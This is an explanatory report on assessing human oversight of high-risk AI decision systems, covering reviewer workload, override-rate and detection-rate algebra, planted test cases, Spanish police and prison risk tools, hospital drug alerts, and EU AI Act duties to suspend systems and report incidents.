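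The March draft lists detailed questions, with a warning that they are not a checklist because which ones apply depends on context. The workload questions cover how long reviewers usually spend on an output, how that time compares with the seriousness of the decision, how many outputs they assess each day and whether there is a daily minimum. The authority questions cover whether reviewers may overrule the algorithm, how easy that is, how often they do it and what happens to them afterwards.

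The draft calls for checking whether overseers can disagree with the AI in practice, as well as whether they have formal permission. In one of its examples, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, and nobody has forbidden the manager to disagree, but the manager has never received instructions for changing the alert in the system. A strict hierarchy or harsh punishment for mistakes can also keep overseers from disagreeing.

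The draft is not entirely clear about punishment. It says that reviewers should not be punished for making a mistake, but also that they may face consequences for incorrect decisions. A reasonable reading is that an honest error should lead to feedback or more training, with discipline reserved for carelessness or bad faith. The draft also recommends planted test cases, which it calls "mystery shopping", but warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question the algorithm.

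The EDPS report defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. The report does not interpret the law, and its standard is more demanding in one respect. A reviewer with plenty of time and full authority could still fail to meet it, as the knee-scan clinicians did on the scans the AI got wrong.

EDPS argues that overseers can use their authority only if they do not fear open or unspoken consequences from their employer. It also describes a case in which overseers had no authority. In 2020, the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

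EDPS recommends regular external audits of overseers and their working conditions as well as the software. One such audit covered VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, and found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS treats this figure as a reason to investigate further, since high agreement can also come from justified trust.

It also recommends keeping overseers alert with a method from airport security. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. This gives screeners regular practice at finding something rare, and lets their employer measure how often they find it.

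### Measures of time, authority and incentives

Four measures cover most of what the two authorities ask about. An assessor can collect them in a few days if the organisation shares its records and lets staff speak in private.

| Measure | Where to find it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | Rotas, case counts and a timed sample of proper reviews | Staff have much less time than the sample took |
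| Effort of an override | Steps, forms and approvals, compared with those for accepting | Accepting takes one click, while overriding takes a written case and a manager's signature |
| Targets | Job targets, bonuses and team dashboards | Staff get credit for closed cases, whether or not the decisions are right |
| Sanctions for disagreement | Handbooks, appraisals, disciplinary files and confidential interviews | Managers question people who override but never people who accept |

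The formula gives the average time staff have per case, but they may spend it unevenly. System logs can help show this if they record when a reviewer opened and decided each case. Very short times are more informative than long ones, because a case can stay open while the reviewer does something else. If a proper review takes four minutes, a median of 20 seconds is strong evidence that most cases are not reviewed properly.

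If overseers must give a reason for rejecting an output but not for accepting one, they can avoid paperwork by accepting. Reasons for overrides are still useful. EDPS notes that overseers may need to explain why they rejected an output, and a provider can do little with an unexplained override. A deployer can instead ask for a short reason in both cases, at least for a random sample of acceptances. EDPS also supports having two people check critical decisions, but if only overrides go to a second person, the rule slows disagreement without catching wrong acceptances.

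**Targets.** EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Many employees processed notices without proper review, influenced by targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. A target can have this effect even if it does not refer to the AI system. In the invented agency, four minutes a case allows each of the 14 caseworkers to close 90 cases a day. If that is also the daily target, a caseworker who makes ten more overrides than usual falls about 33 acceptances behind. A fairer target would count an override as more work than an acceptance and include a check of whether sampled decisions were right.

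Formal rules are a poor guide to sanctions. The Polish handbook mentioned only that the system recorded changes, and a trainer spelled out what that could mean for staff. An assessor should therefore ask overseers what they heard in training, and what happened to the last colleague who wrongly overrode the system and the last who accepted a wrong output. If nobody can remember a case of either kind, the organisation may not be checking decisions at all.

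An organisation cannot learn from overrides unless it records them, but in Poland the recording itself frightened staff. One answer is to review the cases where staff accept the AI's output as closely as those where they override it, and to keep both reviews out of individual appraisals unless they show a pattern of careless work. Staff would still have to trust this arrangement, and the best evidence that they do is a recent case in which someone disagreed with the AI, was mistaken and suffered no harm as a result.

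### When AI output outgrows review in software teams

Software companies offer unusually good data on workload, because their systems record who reviewed each piece of work and whether they wrote anything. Developers submit proposed changes to the code (pull requests), and a colleague normally reviews each one before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged (accepted) changes per engineer within a year.

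The company reached the target in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate counts, starting from 100 changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
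| Changes that a person reviewed | 89 | 211 |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Changes that no person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes in total than before, but the number of changes grew much faster. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. If a written comment is a fair sign of careful reading, the amount of careful review each person could do hardly changed, and they handled the extra load with quick approvals. A company that counted only approvals would have concluded that its reviewers were keeping up.

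Automated reviewers took over much of the rest. The share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, passing the share reviewed by humans soon after the target was announced.

The study also contains evidence that thinner review need not let more errors through. The share of changes that reversed earlier work fell slightly, when it should have risen if reviewers had begun to miss many serious faults. He and colleagues also found no rise in bug fixes following AI-written changes. When human reviewers did look at AI-written changes, they were no more casual about them, and left about 9% more comments than on other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Although the target rewarded accepted changes, the share that the company accepted gradually fell from 91% to 85%.

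Several explanations fit these results. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, the comments people no longer wrote may have been more about style than faults, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slower decline, because many defects, outages and maintenance problems don't show up in reversals. They cite mixed evidence from earlier research. One study found that AI-assisted programming left more of the maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers, while a controlled experiment found that code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to build on.

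The result should only partly reassure a benefits agency or a hospital. A software company can often undo a bad change within minutes, but a family that loses its income for a month may fall behind on rent before anyone corrects the decision. Article 26 also rules out relying on automated reviewers alone for high-risk systems.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much work people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. The invented agency with five caseworkers faces the same choice. It can decide openly which 450 cases get four minutes each, or give all 1,200 cases 90 seconds each and leave tired caseworkers to decide which ones they actually read.

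## What override records show and what they cannot show

Most case-handling software records whether a caseworker accepted or rejected each output, so an agency can calculate its override rate within minutes. The rate is a weak measure of oversight because it counts good and bad overrides together and leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

### Two offices with the same override rate

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to investigate a claim, three quantities determine the result. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. Wrong outputs make up a share *e* of all cases, and overseers override a share *h* of them, which gives *eh*. Correct outputs make up the remaining 1 − *e*, and overseers override a share *f* of those. Adding the two gives

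override rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Reversing a wrong yes-or-no output makes it right, and reversing a correct one makes it wrong. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs people accepted and the correct ones they reversed:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose two benefits offices each handle 10,000 cases with the same software, which gets 500 of them wrong.

| | Office A | Office B |
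|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 400 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 100 of 9,500 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate (*h*) | 80% | 5% |
| False override rate (*f*) | 1.1% | 5% |
| Errors left at the end | 200 | 950 |

Office A's staff removed more than half of the errors, while Office B's staff nearly doubled them, so claimants there would have been better off without any review.

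Combining the two formulas shows how little the override rate settles:

final error rate = *e* + override rate − 2*eh*

If the AI's error rate and the override rate are both 5%, the final error rate can be anything from 0% to 10%, depending on *h*.

Two rules follow from the algebra. Human review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right (80% were right in Office A and 5% in Office B). The detection rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. For example, if a system is wrong 5% of the time and an office overrides 1% of its outputs, the office catches at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override is right.

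Trends in the rate are just as ambiguous. Imagine that an update cuts the software's errors from 500 to 100 and Office A's staff keep working exactly as before. They now catch 80 errors and wrongly reverse about 104 correct outputs. The override rate falls from 5% to 1.8% although the staff are as good as they were, and a manager might mistake the fall for complacency. Their review now leaves 124 errors, whereas the software alone would have made 100.

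### Skill and caution

Two offices can also differ in how readily their staff override, and signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, separates this readiness from skill. Its usual measure of skill is

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal (bell) curve. Office A scores about 3.1. Office B scores zero, since its staff override right and wrong outputs equally often and could have picked the cases by lottery.

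Suppose Office A's manager tells staff to override whenever they have the slightest doubt. If their skill stays the same, they might raise the detection rate from 80% to 95%, but by the formula the false override rate would rise from 1.1% to 6.6%. The office would then miss 25 of the AI's errors instead of 100, but reverse about 630 correct outputs instead of 100. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than seven times as much harm as a wrong reversal.

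The measure *d′* assumes that the evidence varies equally for wrong and correct outputs, which may not be true. CASRA (2019), a Zurich research centre for security screening, describes a study of 124 airport screeners that compared *d′* with two alternatives. Reporting *h* and *f* side by side is enough for most deployers.

### Deciding a sample of cases again

Blind re-review is the most direct way to estimate both rates. A second person decides a random sample of past cases without seeing the AI's output or the first overseer's decision, and the assessor checks that output and decision against the second person's answer.

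The sample has to include accepted outputs. Many organisations would check only the overrides, because there are fewer of them and they have a written reason. That would show how many overrides were right, but not how many errors reviewers accepted. In Office A, 100 of the 9,500 acceptances were errors, so a random sample of 200 acceptances would contain about two. The assessor needs either to sample thousands of acceptances or to sample more heavily where errors are likely and then weight the results to correct for that.

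The second reviewer also makes mistakes, and when AI errors are rare, even a few mistakes distort the result badly. Suppose the reviewer re-decides all 10,000 of Office A's cases and gets a random 2% wrong. Among the 9,400 correct outputs that staff accepted, the reviewer will report 188 errors that do not exist, more than the 100 real ones that staff missed. The office's detection rate will appear to be 58% instead of 80%. Sending every disagreement to a third person who does not know who gave which answer is a sensible precaution.

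Shared beliefs bias the result in the other direction. If the office manual is wrong about seasonal workers, the caseworker, the second reviewer and perhaps the software will all make the same mistake, and the re-review will count it as correct. Blinding can also fail, because the first caseworker's notes often reveal what the software recommended.

### Waiting to see what happens

For forecasts, the organisation can compare decisions with later events, but it often learns what happened for only some of those decisions.

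RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, rates several risks, including the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or break the terms of temporary leave. If staff grant leave when they think the risk is low and refuse it otherwise, the outcome of leave is visible in only two of the four combinations of tool rating and staff judgement, those in which staff thought the risk was low.

| RisCanvi's rating | Staff accept it | Staff override it |
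|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Leave granted, outcome seen | Leave refused, outcome never seen |
| High risk | Leave refused, outcome never seen | Leave granted, outcome seen |

The prison service would find out about prisoners whom staff wrongly trusted, but not about those whom the software and staff wrongly kept inside. Its records would make refusing leave look like a decision that never goes wrong. (The real link is looser, since a high rating does not rule out leave.)

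Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan justice department, ran into this problem. A breach of leave followed only 0.58% of assessments, which the auditors attribute to how few prisoners are ever in a position to commit one. Their reoffending data covered people released in 2015 and followed until 2020, and excluded offences committed on leave or parole before final release.

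The organisation may also record something different from what it wants to know. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* that a return to prison is not necessarily a good proxy for a new offence, because some offenders are never caught.

Decisions also change outcomes. For example, early treatment can make a correct sepsis alert look like a false alarm. A bad outcome also doesn't always mean the forecast was mistaken. When 14 in 100 people rated low-risk come to harm, the rating may have been reasonable for all 100 given what anyone knew at the time. An assessor therefore has to define an error as something a competent overseer could have noticed from the file, and outcomes alone can't show whether the overseer could have noticed it.

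### Planting cases with known errors

Planted test cases measure the detection rate directly, because the assessor chose the errors and already knows the right answers. If overseers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. An office with a target of 80% could not tell from this result whether it had met the target. Catching 180 of 240 would narrow the interval to about 69% to 80%, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. If 12 caseworkers shared the 60 cases equally, each saw five, which is too few to rank them.

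Planted errors reveal nothing about the false override rate. The assessor can estimate that by re-reviewing a sample of overrides, or by planting correct outputs as well. With both rates in hand, the override formula even yields the AI's error rate on live cases:

*e* = (override rate − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

For Office A, this gives (5% − 1.05%) ÷ (80% − 1.05%), or 5%. The calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier to spot, *h* comes out too high and the software looks more accurate than it is.

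### What airports have learned from planted threats

In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to proposals, already familiar by 1964, for keeping people alert while they monitored radar or inspected industrial products. Its established form is threat image projection, which airports use to test screeners with images of fictional weapons.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images. The system aimed to insert a fictional threat into the images of 2.9% of bags. Screeners pressed a button when they suspected a threat, and the system then revealed whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without it.

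To check whether the scores reflected performance with real items, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which roughly means catching 85% of items instead of 79%. This is good evidence that planted tests measure a real skill, though an earlier study by other researchers found such a link in one dataset and none in another.

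The planted images were also easier to spot than real threats, so a screener who catches 90% of them will probably catch a smaller share of real ones. Screeners in another study judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. A benefits office would face the same problem if its invented claimants all had unusually tidy files.

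Judging individual screeners takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed to see about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences rather than chance. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%. In the last six months of the study, reaching 80% took 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. The number had risen because average scores had risen, which made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. Screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the images. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large, representative library of images and allowing for the difficulty of each one.

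At the airport's rate of planting, a caseworker who reviews 86 claims a day would need about eight weeks to see 100 planted errors. Pooling results across caseworkers is faster and may be more useful, because it can reveal bad working conditions. CASRA (2018) cites a study of planted-image data in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when workload was high. A manager who learned this could shorten shifts at the screen instead of disciplining the screeners who had spent the longest there.

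The airport system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags broke rules about liquids or electronics, so the researchers could not calculate a false alarm rate or rule out that a screener had raised their score just by pressing the button more often.

### Planting errors in decisions about people

A fictional gun in a suitcase delays the passenger by a few seconds. But if an assessor tests a benefits caseworker by attaching a false fraud score to a real family's claim, and the caseworker misses it, the family may lose its income.

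The safest design uses invented people and blocks the decision from taking effect. The office then has to keep those people out of payment systems, official statistics and any data later used to train the software. It also has to stop other staff from acting on the invented cases, for example by sending an investigator to visit someone who doesn't exist. Real files with names removed are more convincing, but privacy law still applies if someone could recognise the person.

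Tests also take time away from genuine cases. If 2.9% of the invented agency's 1,200 daily recommendations were planted, caseworkers would spend more than two hours a day on fictitious cases. A lower rate would use less time each day but take longer to produce a usable result.

Frequent tests may keep staff alert but also exaggerate how well they would perform without testing. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who sees threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no planted image is present. They therefore advise airports to continue covert tests alongside planted images.

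In some work, an organisation cannot plant test cases or false scores among live cases. A police officer who interviews a victim of violence cannot be fooled by an invented file, and showing the officer a falsely low score for a real woman would be indefensible. The police can instead test officers on recorded or simulated interviews, but the officers will know they are being tested.

### Police and prison risk scores in Spain

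Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again. In the version that Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) examined, an officer answered 35 questions about the case and the software assigned one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determined how much protection the woman received.

Eticas took the 95% acceptance figure mentioned earlier from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also gives a 2014 study as its source. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that officials still quoted about 95% a decade later. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government has since announced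 a major overhaul of the programme, and Spain's Interior Ministry describes police training on a system called VioGén 2, so the 95% figure does not show how officers treat the new system.

Eticas reports that the older version's rules let officers raise a score but never lower it. Overrides could therefore correct only scores that were too low, and the detection rate for scores that were too high was zero by design.

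Later events show that some women with low scores were in danger. Interior Ministry figures in The New York Times show that about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk reported further harm. The newspaper also found that 55 of 98 women (56%) in a judicial review of homicides had received one of these two ratings. By comparison, Eticas lists about 87% of active cases in 2021 at those levels. The periods and groups differ, but the comparison suggests that the scores gave some indication of who was in danger but missed many of the women who died.

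None of this shows whether officers could have known better. To find out, someone would have to re-review the files of women who were killed, mixed with similar files of women who were not. The reviewer would have to work without knowing which were which, because someone who knows that a woman died will find warning signs in almost any file.

The two estimates for RisCanvi both come from Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department. He told AlgorithmWatch, in *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, that the result matched the decision of the staff who validate it "in 95% of cases, if not more". Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, quotes him as saying that professionals change the rating in only 1% of cases.

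The audit can be used to estimate the most those changes could have achieved. About 29% of the released prisoners in Dribia Data Research's data reoffended. RisCanvi's full questionnaire had rated 19% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 6% of the others. If a "high" rating counts as a prediction that someone will reoffend, the tool was wrong about 28% of people, and staff who changed 1% of ratings could have corrected at most about 4% of those errors. This scoring is harsh because it treats a medium rating as a prediction that someone won't reoffend, and because nobody could have foreseen many of the offences. Camps's 1% may also not hold for every kind of risk.

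The staff have a reasonable defence, since an overseer with no more information than the tool may have little reason to disagree with it. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people who see the same 43 items of information predict about as well as it does. In experiments by Portela and colleagues, all groups predicted more accurately with support from a machine-learning version of the tool. But prison staff interview the prisoners and see them daily, so one would expect them to know something that the 43 items miss in more than one case in a hundred.

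Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, attributes the deference in both systems partly to fear of blame, as in the Polish job centres. That fear could plausibly deter a prison official from releasing someone rated high-risk. It explains less about VioGén, where officers could override a score only to increase protection, and would hardly be blamed for a later attack if they had done so. Workload may matter more there, and Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the scores more when the pandemic added to their work. Martínez Cristóbal concludes that the human oversight required by the AI Act is ineffective in practice. High acceptance rates are compatible with that conclusion but cannot establish it, because neither system's records show how many acceptances were mistakes.

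An override record also leaves out people without a current assessment, because staff have no rating to accept or reject. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do the oversight asked of them. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they produce evidence that their form of oversight works and submit that evidence for public approval. Detection and false override rates from realistic tests might meet that standard, but an acceptance rate of 95% or 99% would not.

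### Hospital drug alerts

Doctors override warnings from prescribing software far more often than Spanish officials override risk scores. The software interrupts a prescription to warn of an allergy, a drug interaction or an unsuitable dose. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and do not use AI, but doctors can likewise accept or reject them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and co-authors, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts.

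Researchers who study medication alerts have gone further than most by checking whether overrides were right. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) found that doctors overrode about 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers examined a set of overrides that also included other kinds of alert, and judged about 60% of them appropriate. They judged nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts appropriate, but only about 2% of overrides of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital that looked only at the average might switch off alerts that protect these patients.

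Applied to 1,000 alerts, these figures give 730 overrides, of which about 438 were right and 292 wrong. The correctness of the 270 accepted alerts is unknown, so the doctors overrode somewhere between 62% and 100% of the useless alerts (the detection rate) and at least 52% of the useful ones (the false override rate). They were good at dismissing useless warnings but poor at heeding useful ones, which cannot be seen from the 73% or the 60% alone.

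Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. In the 2018 study *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Adrian Wong, Amato and colleagues judged 82% of overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

Doctors override 73% of drug alerts and users of VioGén override 5% of its scores, but this difference does not show that doctors are more independent overseers. Many drug alerts are unhelpful, so a doctor who judged every one correctly would still reject a large share. The two rates also have different denominators. VioGén produces a score for every case, whereas prescribing software issues no alert for most prescriptions, and its override records leave out any dangerous prescription that triggered no alert.

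### Why a target would be gamed

Staff could meet a minimum override rate without catching any more errors, though a regulator worried about rubber-stamping may be tempted to demand one.

If an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, and an office overrides 200 of the errors and 20 correct outputs, its override rate is 2.2% and it ends with 320 errors. If its manager then demands a 5% rate, staff need 280 more overrides. They are already catching the errors they can see, so they pick the extra cases more or less at random from the outputs they would have accepted. About nine of those will be errors and 271 will be correct. The office meets its target but ends with 582 errors, more than the 500 the software would have made alone.

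Staff who had to meet a minimum override rate could limit the harm to decisions by making trivial overrides, such as changing a score by one point, or by entering a wrong answer and then correcting it. Either would make the record useless to anyone trying to learn from it. A maximum rate discourages overrides, but staff can still disagree in ways the record doesn't show, as the Polish advisers did when they altered interview answers.

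Staff may still be tempted to game the measure if a score on planted cases replaces the override rate. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to how many planted images they catch, which gives screeners a reason to learn what the images look like. If a benefits office tracks only the detection rate, a caseworker can reach 100% by rejecting every AI recommendation. Any target should therefore also cover the false override rate, and each test should use new cases.

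The override rate is still a useful warning sign, as long as nobody's pay depends on it. If local validation has shown that a system is wrong in 5% of cases, a caseworker who has accepted 2,000 outputs in a row has probably let about 100 errors through. A sudden jump in a team's override rate suggests that the software, the cases or the instructions have changed. Either way, the manager's next step is to have someone decide a sample of the files again.

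## Whether the organisation can stop a system and handle an incident

If a second review of the files confirms that the software has started making new mistakes, somebody has to limit or stop the system, keep the work going without it and find the people it has already harmed. Overriding the mistakes one by one is not enough, and staff who are good at that may never have done these other tasks.

### From the first sign to the repair

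Suppose an update at the invented benefits agency makes the software count last year's income as current, so it recommends refusing people who now earn nothing, most of them seasonal workers. The fault affects 60 of the agency's 1,200 claims a day. Caseworkers catch half of these errors, so the agency wrongly refuses 30 people a day.

Each of the 14 caseworkers sees about four faulty recommendations a day, which may be too few to look like a pattern. The first clear sign of the fault may reach someone else, such as call centre staff who hear from angry claimants but don't know that software scored their claims.

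A caseworker who notices an error may correct the claim and move on without reporting it. Reporting takes extra time, and the only channel may be an IT helpdesk that files the message as a minor software fault. Reports are more useful if one person reads them all on the same day and can see when several colleagues have described the same problem.

Someone then has to decide what to do. Decisions stall when the plan names only a board that meets once a month, when the responsible manager is on leave, or when that manager wants proof of the cause before acting. The manager also has a reason to wait, because they must answer for the backlog created by stopping the software, while claimants bear the harm of leaving it running. In Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, public bodies had warnings and did not act on them.

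The agency could switch the software off or take a smaller step, such as hiding the recommendations for seasonal workers or returning to the previous version. But it may discover that only the provider can do these things, or that switching the software off stops new recommendations while leaving existing ones in the queue, where caseworkers go on accepting them.

While the software is off, the agency's caseworkers have to decide claims by hand. If each claim then takes 12 minutes instead of four, the 14 caseworkers can decide 420 a day, or 35% of the normal volume. The backlog grows by 780 claims a day and reaches 3,900 after five days. Once the software is back, the caseworkers can handle 1,260 claims a day against 1,200 new ones, so they need 65 working days to catch up. Claims may take longer than 12 minutes if staff are out of practice at working unaided. Keeping up with new claims by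 hand would take 26 more people. An agency that cannot hire them for the emergency should at least decide in advance which claims come first, such as those from people with no other income.

A search for seasonal workers would miss other affected cases, such as a claimant who lost an office job and was refused because of the same fault. It would be better to list every refusal made under the faulty version and recalculate each with the right income, which requires logs that record the version used. The agency then has to pay arrears, tell the claimants and stop any debt collection that followed.

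The provider normally repairs the software, but the agency should rerun its stored test cases before switching the software back on. If the mistakes went on for two weeks before anyone reported them, the agency also needs to fix whatever caused the delay.

### The legal duties to suspend and report

Article 26(5) of the AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems two separate duties. The first applies when a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This duty applies even if nobody has been harmed and the deployer does not know the cause of the risk.

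The paragraph does not require the deployer to have a fallback. An agency that cannot work without its software must still suspend it when there is "reason" to suspect a risk, which gives managers a motive to decide that no such reason exists.

The second duty applies after a *serious incident*, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deployer tells the provider first, and the provider reports to the authority under Article 73. The deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, and from Article 26(5).

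| Situation | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use may create a risk | Deployer suspends the system and informs the provider or distributor and the authority | Without undue delay |
| Deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer informs the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| Serious incident, general rule | Provider reports to the authority | As soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of becoming aware |
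| Death | Provider reports to the authority | As soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement across several countries | Provider reports to the authority | Immediately, and within 2 days |
| Deployer cannot reach the provider | Deployer takes over the provider's duties | The same limits |

The law does not define "immediately" or say when a provider counts as unreachable. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes 24 hours for both. A deployer that took the full 24 hours to inform the provider and then waited another 24 for a reply would reach the two-day limit. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so it is safer to start drafting one while waiting.

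The draft also narrows what counts as a serious incident. It would make breaches of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. Wrongly refusing benefits to one family would probably not meet that threshold, though a system that refused people because of their ethnicity could well meet it. The agency in the example might therefore have to suspend its software even if it has no serious incident to report.

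The guidance is late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission opened a consultation on the draft only that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission's 2026 programme, reproduced by the European Office of Cyprus, still listed the guidance as work to be done, and the Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. The consultation page, which predates the Omnibus, gives August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. This matters little for deployers, because they take on duties under Article 73 only through Article 26(5), which starts on the same delayed dates as their other duties.

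AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, has filled some of the gap with a non-binding guide. One of its two examples is a system for granting financial aid to poor families. The guide lists contact with the provider and the authority among the things organisations need to arrange. Its short list of deadlines leaves out the two-day limit for widespread infringements, so a deployer should take the deadlines from the article itself.

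For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, while medical device law governs reports of physical harm. If the hospital's head-scan tool misses a bleed and the patient dies, the provider reports the death under medical device law. Article 26(5) contains no matching exception, so on its wording the hospital would still have to inform the provider immediately.

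Quick repairs can interfere with the investigation. A provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the incident's causes. The draft guidance gives software updates and changes to log files as examples of such alterations. A deployer should therefore save its logs and record the version number before it accepts a patch.

### Timing the response

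An assessor can divide the response into three intervals and look for them in the records of past incidents.

| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| First sign to report | The earliest complaint, override note or change in the figures that should have raised suspicion | Someone tells the person who can decide |
| Report to decision | That person receives the report | They record what they decided and why |
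| Decision to halt | They record the decision | The last affected output reaches a caseworker |

If the invented agency takes six working days to report, three to decide and one to halt, it wrongly refuses 300 people after the first sign of a problem. Halting within half an hour instead of a day would spare nearly 30 of them, while deciding on the day of the report would spare up to 90. Halting quickly would matter more for an insulin pump, which can injure someone within minutes.

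The assessor has to judge when the first interval started, and an assessor who knows how the incident ended will tend to date it too early. The fault also began before anyone could have seen a sign of it. A drill avoids both problems because the assessor knows when the fault started.

For the search that follows, the useful measure is

share found = affected cases found ÷ all affected cases

After a real incident, nobody knows the total number of wrongly decided cases, but the agency can estimate it by rechecking a random sample of the cases its search did not flag. Suppose the search finds 240 wrongful refusals and leaves 2,000 refusals unflagged. If 6 in a sample of 200 unflagged refusals turn out to be wrong, about 60 of the 2,000 are wrong, and the search found roughly 240 of 300 wrongful refusals, or 80%. With a sample this small, the true percentage found could be from about 65% to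 90%.

Assessing the fallback requires knowing what share of normal volume staff can handle without the system, which is 35% in the example, and whether they can handle all the urgent cases. An agency that can't handle its normal volume this way may still be able to handle every urgent case.

### A drill for a benefits office

The fictional agency could rehearse the whole sequence in a week. The assessor creates 50 claims from invented people, blocks any payments and attaches recommendations with the income fault. Twelve of the claimants are not seasonal workers, so a search by occupation will miss them. Managers know about the drill, but caseworkers do not know the date. The pass marks are illustrative and are not taken from any law or standard.

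| When | What the assessor does | What the agency has to do | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Releases the faulty claims into the queue | Notice the pattern and report it | Report by 15:00 |
| On the report | Announces that the usual decision-maker is on leave | Have a deputy decide whether to limit or stop the software | Within 1 hour |
| On the decision | Times the halt | Switch the software off for seven caseworkers and clear its recommendations from their queues | Within 30 minutes |
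| Monday and Tuesday | Plays the provider and does not answer | Save the logs, record the attempts and draft a report to the authority | First attempt within 2 hours of the decision, draft ready 24 hours later |
| Tuesday | Keeps the software off for the seven | Decide real claims by hand | All 150 urgent claims decided that day |
| Wednesday | Asks for a list of affected claims | Search the records and correct the decisions | At least 45 of the 50 found, with no more than 10 listed by mistake |
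| Friday | Supplies a repair that still fails for one group | Rerun the stored test cases before restarting | Staff find the failure and keep the software off |

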